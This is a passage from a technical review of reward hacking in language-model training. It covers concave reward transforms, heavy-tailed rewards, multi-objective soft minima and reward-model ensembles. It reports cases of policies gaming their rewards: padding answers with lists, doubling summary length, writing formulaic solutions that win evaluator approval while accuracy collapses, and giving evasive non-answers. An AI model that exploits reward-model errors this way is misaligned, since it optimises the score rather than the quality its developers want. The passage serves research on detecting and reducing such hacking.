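The clipping method in the table also imposes a ceiling, but that ceiling depends on the running mean, so it rises with the policy's scores. The policy can therefore keep increasing its reward by moving further into the region where the reward model is unreliable.

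Fixed ceilings and sigmoids rely on the reward model being more accurate at ordinary scores than at very high ones. Fu and colleagues found some support for this in the methods that transform the score, where the reward model's predicted chance of beating a reference answer agreed well with the judge's win rate up to about 80%, after which the win rate fell. A chance of 80% corresponds to a centred score of about 1.4, where the sigmoid's slope is still 0.16, compared with a maximum of 0.25. The sigmoid therefore still rewards score increases in the unreliable region, though by shrinking amounts.

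### Reward scale and the critic

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. The transform is linear at any moment, so it introduces no risk aversion, but its win rate was still 67.0%, close to the sigmoid's 70.8%.

A likely reason is the size of the rewards. If scores range from −4 to 6, min-max scaling divides every difference between scores by 10, which has the same effect on the best policy as raising the KL coefficient β from 0.005 to 0.05. Because all the treatments used the same β, those that shrank the rewards effectively had a stronger KL penalty. Part of the benefit of the sigmoid, which compresses all scores into the range from 0 to 1, probably also comes from this stronger penalty. The comparison at matched KL by Wang and colleagues largely avoids this confounder.

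Dividing by the running standard deviation is also linear, and the policy trained with it collapsed. This fits the explanation, because the range of a set of scores is at least twice its standard deviation and usually several times as large, so min-max scaling shrinks rewards more. The two methods also differ over time, since min-max scaling makes each point count for less whenever the policy reaches a new highest score, which resembles diminishing gains over training.

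Scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two results from Fu and colleagues suggest that the transform's shape matters in addition to its range. When they trained on raw scores with a KL coefficient of 0.1, the run ended with reward-model scores similar to the sigmoid's but had a consistently lower win rate. They also tried a bounded function of the centred score that rises slowly at first and then accelerates. It had a lower win rate than the sigmoid early in training and showed hacking later.

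Fu and colleagues offer another explanation, based on PPO's critic. The critic is a second network that predicts the reward still to come, so that training can reinforce outputs that do better than expected. It learns by minimising the squared error of its predictions, so rewards ten times as large produce squared errors a hundred times as large for the same relative mistake. Fu and colleagues suggest that large rewards make the critic inaccurate, which makes policy updates unstable and too aggressive. Their training curves show a steadier critic under the sigmoid than under raw scores.

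If the critic is the main cause, the benefit has little to do with how the transform ranks exploits and honest answers, and any method that keeps rewards small could provide it. The critic's role could also help explain why the log-sigmoid did worse than the sigmoid. An answer 10 points below the reference gets about −10 under the log-sigmoid but almost 0 under the sigmoid, so the critic may still have to predict large values under the log-sigmoid. Nobody seems to have tested this by matching the size of the critic's rewards under the two curves.

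### Training that normalises scores

GRPO has no critic, and it divides scores by their standard deviation within each group. In Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs with Gemma2-2B, min-max scaling gave about the same scores as no treatment, because it is linear and the normalisation cancels any linear change. The sigmoid was slightly better than no treatment, but only late in training.

This weaker effect could mean that much of the benefit under PPO came from reward scale and the critic. But we would also expect it if diminishing gains were the main cause, because normalisation can widen the gaps again after the transform has shrunk them.

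*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this amplification in image generation, without any concave transform. Reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images made from the same prompt. Normalisation then magnifies the small differences, and the generator over-optimises them even though they may be noise.

Limiting the reward's size does not prevent this. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines language-model agents that earned an extra reward for predicting their next observation. The prediction scores were limited to the range 0 to 1, but they still dominated the normalised update when they caused most of the variation within a group.

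The formula for the best policy therefore does not apply directly to standard GRPO. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO comes close to the usual objective again if it subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation and uses the usual form of the KL penalty. Baldo and colleagues omitted the division. A developer who wants diminishing gains to affect training as intended has a similar reason to omit it.

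### Diminishing gains and aversion to variance

In the running example, the exploit always scores 6 and the honest answer always scores 2. The log-sigmoid cuts the exploit's uplift from 2,981 to 1.28. Because neither score varies, a difference in variance cannot explain this reduction.

Variation in the exploit's score has little effect when scores are this high. Suppose the exploit comes in two equally common versions, one scoring 5 and the other 7. Their combined uplift over the honest answer is 1.279 instead of 1.283, so the variation reduces the uplift by about 0.3%.

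Variation in a strategy's scores can help it even when the transform is concave, because training can shift probability towards the strategy's best outputs. A strategy's total weight in the best policy depends on the average of e^(u/β) over the outputs that the starting model would produce with it. For the log-sigmoid, this is the average of σ(r)^(1/β), which is convex for centred scores below log(1/β), or about 3 when β = 0.05. At that value of β, an honest strategy whose outputs score 1 or 3 equally often gets about 2.4 times as much weight as one that always scores 2, even though the steady strategy has a higher average log-sigmoid.

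This advantage exists only if the policy can learn which outputs score better. If the variation comes from a random grader or environment, the advantage disappears and the transform favours the steadier strategy.

Dividing all the raw scores by 32, a linear rescaling with no risk aversion, also lowers the exploit's uplift over the good honest answer to about 1.28. But it lowers the good answer's uplift over the poor one from 2,981 to 1.28, so the policy hardly improves. The log-sigmoid leaves that uplift at about 55. Its curve preserves most of the incentive to improve poor answers but weakens the incentive to go beyond good ones, and under the KL penalty the weaker incentive moves the policy less. Without the penalty, or some other limit on training, even a gap of 0.124 would let the exploit take over.

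## Kinds of hacking that concave transforms discourage

A concave transform can rank honest answers above an exploit whose scores are riskier, meaning that they fall short of some threshold by more on average. An exploit's scores can be riskier because it rarely works or because it sometimes backfires. When training adds several rewards together, a similar effect discourages exploits that raise one reward and lower another.

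### Rare jackpots

Suppose an exploit has a 1% chance of scoring 1,000 and otherwise scores 0, while honest answers always score 5. The exploit's raw scores average 10, twice the honest average. With a hard cap of 5, the exploit averages 0.05 and honest answers still average 5.

A cap can still be necessary even when a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can stay almost identical to the starting model and still reach an arbitrarily high average score. Scores are heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−a·x) as x grows.

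The proof constructs such a policy. Shift the scores so that the starting model averages 0, and let T(t) be the chance that one of its outputs scores above t. Pick a target c and a high threshold t, then scale up the probability of all outputs that score above t until together they have probability c/t. Scale down the rest to compensate. The high-scoring outputs now add at least c to the average, because they occur with probability c/t and each scores more than t. The change costs a KL distance of at most about

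(c/t) · log(1/T(t)).

For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t. Raising t therefore shrinks the KL distance towards zero, while the average stays at about c or higher.

The table applies this construction to a starting model whose chance of scoring above x is 1/x² for any x above 1. The model's average score is 2, and c is 10.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t: starting model | New policy | New average score | KL distance |
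|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 21.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22.0 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22.0 | 0.00015 |

In the last row, the new policy departs from the starting model about once in 100,000 outputs, but its average score is 11 times as high. If the chance of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, the KL distance would stay close to 10 at all three thresholds.

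If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, these policies are no better than the starting model, because almost all of their outputs are the same as the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues note that these are only one family of high-scoring policies and training may produce others. But the KL-penalised objective no longer has a best policy, because the number Z that should make that policy's probabilities add up to 1 is infinite.

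### Capping each score or capping the average

According to Kwa and colleagues, bounding the reward prevents this failure if the bound applies to each output's score, but not if it applies only to the average score.

Suppose the designers cap the average at 5. The jackpot policy's average of 10 then counts as 5, the same as the honest policy's. The honest policy may have had to change most of its outputs to reach its average, while the jackpot policy changed only one in a hundred. If the jackpot policy has a lower KL penalty as a result, it scores higher overall. Kwa and colleagues argue that when the objective applies a bounded function to the average of a heavy-tailed reward, every near-optimal policy has roughly the same true quality as the starting model. Once the bounded reward is near its maximum, a policy can improve its score only by reducing its KL distance.

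A per-sample transform can also compress high scores too little. If the chance of a score above x is 1/x², the chance that its square root exceeds x is 1/x⁴, which is still heavy-tailed. The chance that its logarithm exceeds x is e^(−2x), which is light-tailed, but the KL-penalised objective then has a best policy only if β is above 0.5. Hard caps and the log-sigmoid have an upper limit, so a best policy exists for any positive β.

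Upper limits on reward do harm when very high scores reflect real success. A stock-trading agent should take huge gains and losses into account, and Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping its profits would remove the incentive to do so. The clipped reward would then itself be misspecified. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in the game's score to between −1 and 1. This does less harm when the score was never exactly what the designers wanted.

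If the policy learns to produce the jackpot reliably, the exploit scores 5 on every attempt under the cap, the same as the honest answers.

### Are reward-model scores heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, and so light-tailed. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores on 30,000 random sequences were harder to classify, but this matters less because no useful starting model produces random tokens.

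They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored about 2.2, against a base score of about 0.3, and Llama would almost never have produced it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would be a KL distance of about 13 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average score. In a heavy-tailed case, the same KL distance would allow a much larger gain.

Newer measurements mostly agree. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, sampled 5,000 completions from each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model, were irregular overall, but their upper tail closely followed a normal curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that scores need not be normal.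 They could still be light-tailed, since a skewed distribution can have a light tail.

Samples of this size provide little information about very rare outputs. An exploit that the starting model produces once in a million attempts would probably not appear in any of them. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also consider open reward models to be roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they describe an attack that searches directly over tokens and finds nonsensical text with abnormally high rewards.

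Zhang and colleagues deliberately made reward scores heavy-tailed to see what would happen. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and a KL penalty, using a small reward model whose scores they raised to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their sign. This preserves the order of the scores but makes each further point count for more at high scores, the opposite of what a concave transform does. They evaluated the policy with a stronger reward model that they did not use in training. As the policy moved away from the starting model, the training score generally kept rising, while the evaluator's score rose and then collapsed. With the original scores, the two diverged less clearly.

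The ranking of outputs was the same in every run, so the result supports the view that the shape of the reward curve matters. It does not show that ordinary reward models need flattening, because the researchers had to introduce the heavy tails themselves. The evaluator's score also became much more stable when they replaced the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making particular outputs far more likely.

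If reward models are usually light-tailed, jackpots cannot explain most observed reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, then quality can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Earlier experiments found that quality fell under strong optimisation, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality.

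### Wrong answers with widely spread scores

Kwa and colleagues give an example of such dependence. True quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 get a random error with a variance of 4, and all others get no error. The reward is correct on average at every level of quality, and its tails are light. Yet average quality approaches 0 among outputs with extremely high scores, because mediocre outputs with large errors are more common there than excellent outputs with no error.

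Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same effect for questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n picks a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. For normally distributed scores, the highest of n draws is roughly μ + σ · √(2 · log n), so the group with the larger spread eventually wins, whatever the means. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, the two maxima meet at about

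n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 · (σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong.

Suppose the reward scores of correct answers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while those of wrong answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Then n* is about 7. Best-of-n helps at first, but with many more samples it almost always picks a wrong answer. The formula is only a rough guide at such small numbers. Yano and colleagues report that real reward-model scores were consistent with their theory.

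A concave transform cannot help best-of-n here because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can help training. With β = 0.5, if the policy can learn which outputs score well, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of wrong answers relative to correct ones by about 1.65, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by about 0.70. Training on raw scores favors wrong answers because a few of them score very high, and the log-sigmoid compresses those high scores.

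### Exploits that sometimes fail

Many exploits work most of the time and cost the policy dearly when they fail. A shortcut may break the task, or a check may catch it. Suppose that an exploit scores 3 with probability 0.9 and −7 with probability 0.1, while honest answers always score 1.8. The exploit averages 2.0, so training on the average favours it. Under exponential utility with k = 0.5, its certainty equivalent is

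−(1/0.5) · log(0.9 · e^(−1.5) + 0.1 · e^(3.5)) ≈ −2.5.

The honest answers are worth 1.8 under either objective. The two strategies tie at k ≈ 0.04, so even slight risk aversion reverses the preference.

The protection depends on the grader giving failed exploits low scores. If the grader scores a failure as a slightly weak answer, giving it 1 instead of −7, the exploit's certainty equivalent at k = 0.5 is about 2.7, and the transform favors the exploit. A grader that never detects the failures gives the exploit 3 every time, so the exploit carries no risk.

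With pass-or-fail rewards, curvature matters only if a separate penalty for detected exploits adds a third possible score.

The effect also depends on whether the policy can learn which versions of the exploit fail, or whether random checks or an unpredictable environment cause the failures. The table shows how much training multiplies the odds of the exploit relative to honest answers, assuming β is 0.5 and training reaches the best policy.

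| Failures | Raw score | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can learn which versions fail | 9.9 | 1.11 |
| Policy cannot predict them | 1.49 | 0.31 |

The log-sigmoid reduces the odds in both rows, but the exploit becomes less common than before, relative to honest answers, only when the failures are unpredictable. Random checks and concave rewards therefore complement each other.

Risk aversion also rewards the policy for making the exploit more reliable. Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 5% raises the exploit's average by 0.5 points, but it raises the certainty equivalent at k = 0.5 by about 1.3. A risk-neutral objective favours the exploit once it fails less than 12% of the time, while the risk-averse one favours it only below about 0.6%. If training can get the failure rate that low, the remaining exploit is the steady kind that risk aversion does not discourage. A low failure rate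 in the grader's records may also mean that the grader misses more failures, so developers need another way to measure it.

### Gains on one reward bought with losses on another

Developers often train on several rewards at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Adding raw scores lets a large gain on one make up for a serious loss on the other. Suppose a vague refusal scores 6 for harmlessness and −2 for helpfulness, while a reasonable answer scores 1.5 on both. The refusal wins on the raw total, 4 to 3. Applying the log-sigmoid to each score before adding changes the totals to −2.13 for the refusal and −0.40 for the reasonable answer, so the reasonable answer wins.

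Here the spread is across the different rewards for a single output. Jensen's inequality applies in the same way, with these rewards in place of random outcomes. For a given raw total, applying a concave transform to each score before summing gives a lower result when the scores are uneven than when they are equal.

Wang and colleagues interpret the sum of the transformed scores as a logical AND. Each transformed score is the log of the probability that the answer is good in one respect, so adding the scores multiplies the probabilities. If the judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer, the sum is the log of the probability that the answer is good in every respect. For example, an answer with a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties has an 81% chance of being good on both, while an answer with chances of 99% and 45% has about a 45% chance. The two answers' raw scores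 add up to the same total, so training on that total would not favour either answer.

The researchers compared this sum with a weighted sum of raw scores, for which they tried nine weights and reported the best results. They counted an answer as a win only if their larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum won more often, both in best-of-n and in training with a KL penalty. It also produced answers whose two scores were closer together.

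The advantage already appeared when the policy had moved only a little from the starting model, where Wang and colleagues expect little reward hacking. They attribute this part to the AND effect. The gap became much wider at larger KL distances, which they attribute to reduced hacking. Both attributions are interpretations, since the comparison changes both the incentive for high scores and the balance between the rewards.

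### A steeper penalty for low scores

Maura-Rivero and colleagues take their transform from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe utility functions. One condition is that the slope approaches zero as consumption grows, and another is that it becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. The version they selected is

u(r) = log(1 + r − τ) when r is above τ, and u(r) = b · (r − τ) otherwise.

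The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score, and b sets the penalty for scores below it. Gemma 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, was trained on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward. Only the harmlessness reward was transformed, with τ = 0 and b = 2.

A larger Gemma model then compared each version's answers with those of a policy trained on the plain sum. The table gives the share of comparisons each version won, counting ties as half, so 0.50 means it did as well as the plain sum.

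| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full transform | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Without the steeper penalty (b = 1) | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Without the flattening above the threshold | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Removing the steeper penalty did much more damage than removing the flattening. This suggests that most of the benefit came from how the transform treated low scores rather than from limiting the reward for very high ones. The version without flattening is still concave, because its slope falls from 2 to 1 at the threshold.

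However, the drop in helpfulness is hard to explain. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that the policy without the steeper penalty had become evasive. Weakening the penalty for harmful answers should, if anything, make a policy less evasive. The result may depend on details of the training run, and the researchers report that the method is sensitive to its settings.

Their examples include apparent hacking under the plain sum. When asked how to check whether a surge protector still works, the policy trained with the plain sum responded that it did not understand the question, added a smiley face and then disclaimed being a doctor. The policy trained with the transform also expressed uncertainty at first, but suggested plugging the device in to see whether it lit up. A few chosen examples don't show how often either behaviour occurred.

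### Penalising uneven scores across objectives

In *RVPO*, researchers at Apple applied risk aversion directly across objectives. For each answer, they normalised the score on every objective within a group of answers to the same prompt. They then combined the normalised scores Z₁ to Z_M with a soft minimum:

−(1/k) · log( (1/M) · Σ e^(−k·Zⱼ) ).

This is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, with the M objectives in place of random outcomes. For small k, it is approximately the average minus k/2 times the variance across objectives. As k grows, it approaches the lowest score.

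Suppose a group contains 16 answers and k is 2. One answer is the only one to fail a criterion, and its normalised scores on the other four criteria are 0. Its average is −0.77, but its soft minimum is −3.07. If it were the only answer to pass that criterion, its average would be 0.77 and its soft minimum only 0.11. Under the soft minimum, an exploit that gains on one criterion by failing another therefore loses much more than it gains.

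The researchers trained Qwen models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 criteria. A language model judged whether each answer met each criterion. They mainly compared their method with GDPO, which normalises the scores in the same way and then averages them. They evaluated the policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with its own scoring criteria. The table gives averages over five training runs.

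| Model size | GDPO, best checkpoint | GDPO, end of training | Soft minimum, best checkpoint | Soft minimum, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.214 | 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.207 | 0.042 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The soft minimum mostly prevented later declines. GDPO's best 7-billion-parameter checkpoints scored 43.1% on communication quality but only 12.3% on completeness, which is consistent with policies trading one objective for another. GDPO was not always the strongest alternative, however. The 7-billion-parameter policies trained on a single overall score from the judge ended at 0.160, slightly above those trained on the soft minimum.

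Focusing on the lowest score is a drawback when that score is unreliable. In a test on the smallest model, the researchers randomly corrupted the verdicts on one criterion. At the highest noise level, a hard minimum gave that criterion about 2.1 times the weight it would have if all criteria counted equally, compared with about 1.2 times for the soft minimum. The researchers detected no effect on HealthBench scores.

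### Exploits that raise every reward

Combining rewards in these ways discourages a trade only if one of the rewards measures what is lost. If developers score an answer for politeness and clarity but not accuracy, an exploit that sacrifices accuracy looks balanced.

A more serious limit is that an exploit can raise every reward at once. Adding 3 to every component raises the soft minimum by exactly 3, so the exploit keeps its whole advantage. Under the log-sigmoid, an exploit that scores 6 on both helpfulness and harmlessness still has a higher total than honest answers that score 2 on both. With β = 0.5, its odds relative to honest answers rise by a factor of about 1.64, compared with 1.28 for a single reward.

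This is plausible when one model judges all the criteria, as in the medical experiments of *RVPO*. If that judge overrates confident answers, confidence may raise the scores for both accuracy and completeness. The errors in the corruption tests were independent for each answer, so the tests do not cover judges whose errors depend on a feature of the output.

### How the spread of scores determines the effect

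The table gives the conditions under which a concave objective discourages each kind of exploit. For comparison, it also includes steady exploits and exploits that raise every reward.

| Class of exploit | Spread of its scores | Effect of concavity | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare jackpot | Extremely high on a few outputs and low on the rest | Strong discouragement | The transform limits each score, not the average, and the policy cannot produce the jackpot at will |
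| Wrong answers with widely spread scores | Lower on average, with some very high scores | Discouragement | Training averages the transformed scores; best-of-n gets no benefit |
| Exploit that sometimes fails | Usually high, occasionally very low | Discouragement, plus pressure towards greater reliability | The grader scores failures low, and the policy cannot predict them |
| Gain on one reward, loss on another | Uneven across the rewards for one output | Discouragement | Some reward registers the loss, and the concave function applies before or during the combination |
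| Gain on every reward | Even across the rewards | No reversal in favour of honest answers | A KL penalty can still limit how common the exploit becomes |
| Steady exploit of a single reward | Little or none | No penalty, and possibly an advantage over more variable honest answers | A KL penalty can still limit how common the exploit becomes |

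## Aversion to reward-model uncertainty and errors that all models share

A concave objective does not penalise a steady exploit, but several reward models may still score that exploit differently. Penalising these differences can deter some steady exploits, but not those that all the models score too highly.

### Combining several reward models

A reward-model ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines their scores into one number. That number can be the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The last two penalize disagreement among the models.

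The table applies these rules to five reward models. The honest answer has a true quality of 2.5, and both exploits have a true quality of 1.

| | Honest answer | Exploit that one model overrates | Exploit that all models overrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.7, 2.4, 2.5, 2.3, 2.6 | 9, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.2, 4.8 |
| First model alone | 2.7 | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Median | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
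| Minimum | 2.3 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 2.36 | −0.03 | 4.86 |

If a developer trains on the first model alone, the exploit in the middle column scores 9 every time, so its output variance is zero. No increasing transform can put the honest answer ahead. Averaging the five models cuts the exploit's lead to half a point, and subtracting more than about 0.17 standard deviations puts the honest answer ahead.

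A concave function can do the same if the developer applies it to each model's score before averaging. With the square root, the exploit's certainty equivalent is 2.45, just below the honest answer's 2.50. If the developer applies the square root after averaging, the exploit still ranks higher, because its average score is 3 and the honest answer's is 2.5.

None of this helps with the exploit in the last column. The models' scores for it have the same standard deviation as their scores for the honest answer, about 0.14, so subtracting any multiple of the standard deviation from each leaves the exploit 2.5 points ahead. A policy that always produces this exploit also has no output variance. If training penalises disagreement between the models, exploits of this kind are the most likely to remain.

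Aversion to disagreement also has drawbacks. If the minimum score is used, a good answer can be rejected because one model underrates it. Subtracting the standard deviation gives the exploit in the middle column a score of −0.03, lower than any model's score for it. The exploit therefore ranks below an answer that all five models score at 0.5, even though every model scores the exploit higher.

These comparisons require a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry formula does not supply. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, the minimum always comes from that model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by training the reward models with a small added penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

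### How different the models need to be

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models built from different pretrained models. A finetune ensemble combines five built from the same pretrained model, which differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

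The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often gave their highest scores to different summaries. When two of them scored the same 16 summaries, they gave their highest score to the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% of the time if they did not.

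The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat a summary from the starting model, according to a larger reward model.

| Rule | Pretrain ensemble, 3 billion parameters | Finetune ensemble, 3 billion parameters | Pretrain ensemble, 220 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 72.1% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 73.1% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 71.5% |
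| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 72.7% |

A single reward model scored 85.3% on average at the larger size and 68.5% at the smaller. Penalising the spread of the models' scores added one percentage point over plain averaging for the small models and nothing for the large ones, so most of the gain came from averaging, which neither penalises nor rewards disagreement.

The researchers also trained policies with PPO at several strengths of the KL penalty. When the reward was the mean of a pretrain ensemble of the smallest reward models, the evaluator's average score for the summaries rose from −0.96 to −0.34 as the KL coefficient fell from 0.5 to 0.03. At a coefficient of 0.01, it dropped back to −0.82, although the policy was freer to raise its training score. A single small reward model did worse, ending at −1.78. With the largest models, the evaluator's score rose with each reduction in the coefficient.

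That evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model not trained on that data detected more reward hacking.

### Errors that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for habits that policies acquired even when they trained against the mean of a pretrain ensemble. They found several:

- On a dialogue task, about 50% of answers came to contain lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons.
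- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage that they copied from the post.
- When the reward measured whether summaries of news articles were factually consistent with the article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a simple preference for lists in the data does not explain why the reward models overrated them. Three of the five reward models, when used alone, also led to lists in about half of the answers. A rule more conservative than the mean might have helped if the other two models scored lists lower, but these results cover only the mean.

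Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models extrapolate in the same way. An ensemble can give useful estimates of uncertainty for answers near the boundary between good and bad in its training data. Training the policy moves it away from that region, to outputs where all the models may be wrong in the same direction and show little disagreement.

Lists became less common under Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid transform, which suggests that a concave transform can weaken such a habit even if all the reward models share the error. An ensemble and a transform could therefore be useful together.

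### What disagreement can reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for what disagreement leaves out. Consider candidate answers to one prompt and J judges with the same zero point. Judge j's error on an answer is c + uⱼ, where all the judges share c and only judge j makes the error uⱼ. If these parts are independent and average zero across the candidates, and each uⱼ has variance Var(u), then

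variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1) / J) · Var(u).

Disagreement here is the variance of the judges' scores for a single answer. Suppose there are five judges. The mean score's error has a variance of 1 if Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 0, and also if Var(c) is 0 and Var(u) is 5. The judges never disagree in the first case, but their expected disagreement is 4 in the second.

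Adding judges shrinks only the second part of the error. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, J judges reduce the variance as much as J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ) independent ones would. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

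They also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. Adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If all five judges give scores near 5, the true quality could be 5 with no shared error or 1 with a shared error of 4, and the scores fit both equally well. To tell these apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a verified answer, or an assumption about the errors.

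The remaining error does more harm when the search covers more answers. If the mean score's error has light tails and a variance-like bound v, the highest-scoring of K candidates is overrated by at most √(2·v·log K) on average, apart from any error common to all answers to the prompt. With v = 1, this limit is 2.6 points for 32 candidates and 3.7 for 1,024.

Afrin and Shihab then compared six rules on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five judges helped to select one. The mean selected a correct answer on 10.0% of the 120 test problems. The minimum, a penalty for disagreement and a rule that weighted judges by their error patterns each reached 10.8%, while the best single judge reached 7.5%. None of the differences from the mean was statistically clear. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%.

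Penalising disagreement can also fail when disagreement is a poor sign of error. Afrin and Shihab cite Gleave and Irving, who found only a weak relationship between a reward model's estimated uncertainty and its actual error.

### An ensemble that training still exploited

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model long enough for an ensemble to fail. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics by asking an evaluator model, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". At first the policy evaluated its own answers, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%.

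With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with repeated final answers and claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion. The researchers compare the evaluator's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given.

They then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy again collapsed as the reward rose. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly even when the answer was wrong.

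This ensemble already penalised disagreement, because it took the logarithm of each evaluator's probability before averaging, and the logarithm is concave. If three evaluators give a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the average log-probability is the same as if all four had given 0.29, whereas the ordinary average is 0.68. The logarithm also flattened the reward for very confident approval, much like an uncentred log-sigmoid. But the training objective had no KL penalty, so even a small remaining advantage could keep moving the policy towards the exploit.

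Rentschler and Roberts got better results when they returned to self-evaluation and included the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for some prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of prompts and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. They attribute this to the examples anchoring the evaluator's idea of correctness.

The logarithm may also have contributed, by penalizing rare failures heavily. Suppose honest answers always get a probability of 0.9, while an exploit gets 0.99 on the 99% of prompts without a known answer. If the reward were the probability itself, the exploit would average at least 0.98 and win even if it got 0 on all the other prompts. Under the logarithm, the exploit loses if its probability on those prompts is below about 0.00007. Known answers can turn a steady exploit into one that sometimes fails, the kind that concave rewards discourage.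 Rentschler and Roberts did not isolate this effect.

### Less movement where the score is uncertain

Subtracting the spread from the score is not the only way to use disagreement. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the mean score as it is and weight the KL penalty by the variance σ²(x, y) of the reward models' scores. For each output, training uses

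r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)).

In the first five-model case, the exploit's variance is 9.2 and the honest answer's is 0.02, so the weight on the exploit's KL cost is 460 times as large as the weight on the honest answer's.

When all the models share an error, the same weighting can make matters worse, because their agreement weakens the KL penalty and lets the policy exploit the error more. Suppose typical answers have a variance of 1, and the developer has chosen the penalty's strength for them. If a prompt has only two possible answers, an exploit that scores 5 and another answer that scores 2.5, and both have a variance of 1, the exploit's uplift is e^2.5, or about 12. If both variances are 0.02, as in the second five-model case, the weighting cuts the penalty to a fiftieth and the uplift becomes e^125.

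Banerjee and colleagues' theory excludes this case. It assumes that each score equals the true quality plus normally distributed noise that averages zero and is independent across outputs. Under this assumption, they prove that their method is no more likely than an ordinary constraint to produce a policy worse than the starting one, provided that the variance-aware policy is chosen from a region no larger than the ordinary policy's.

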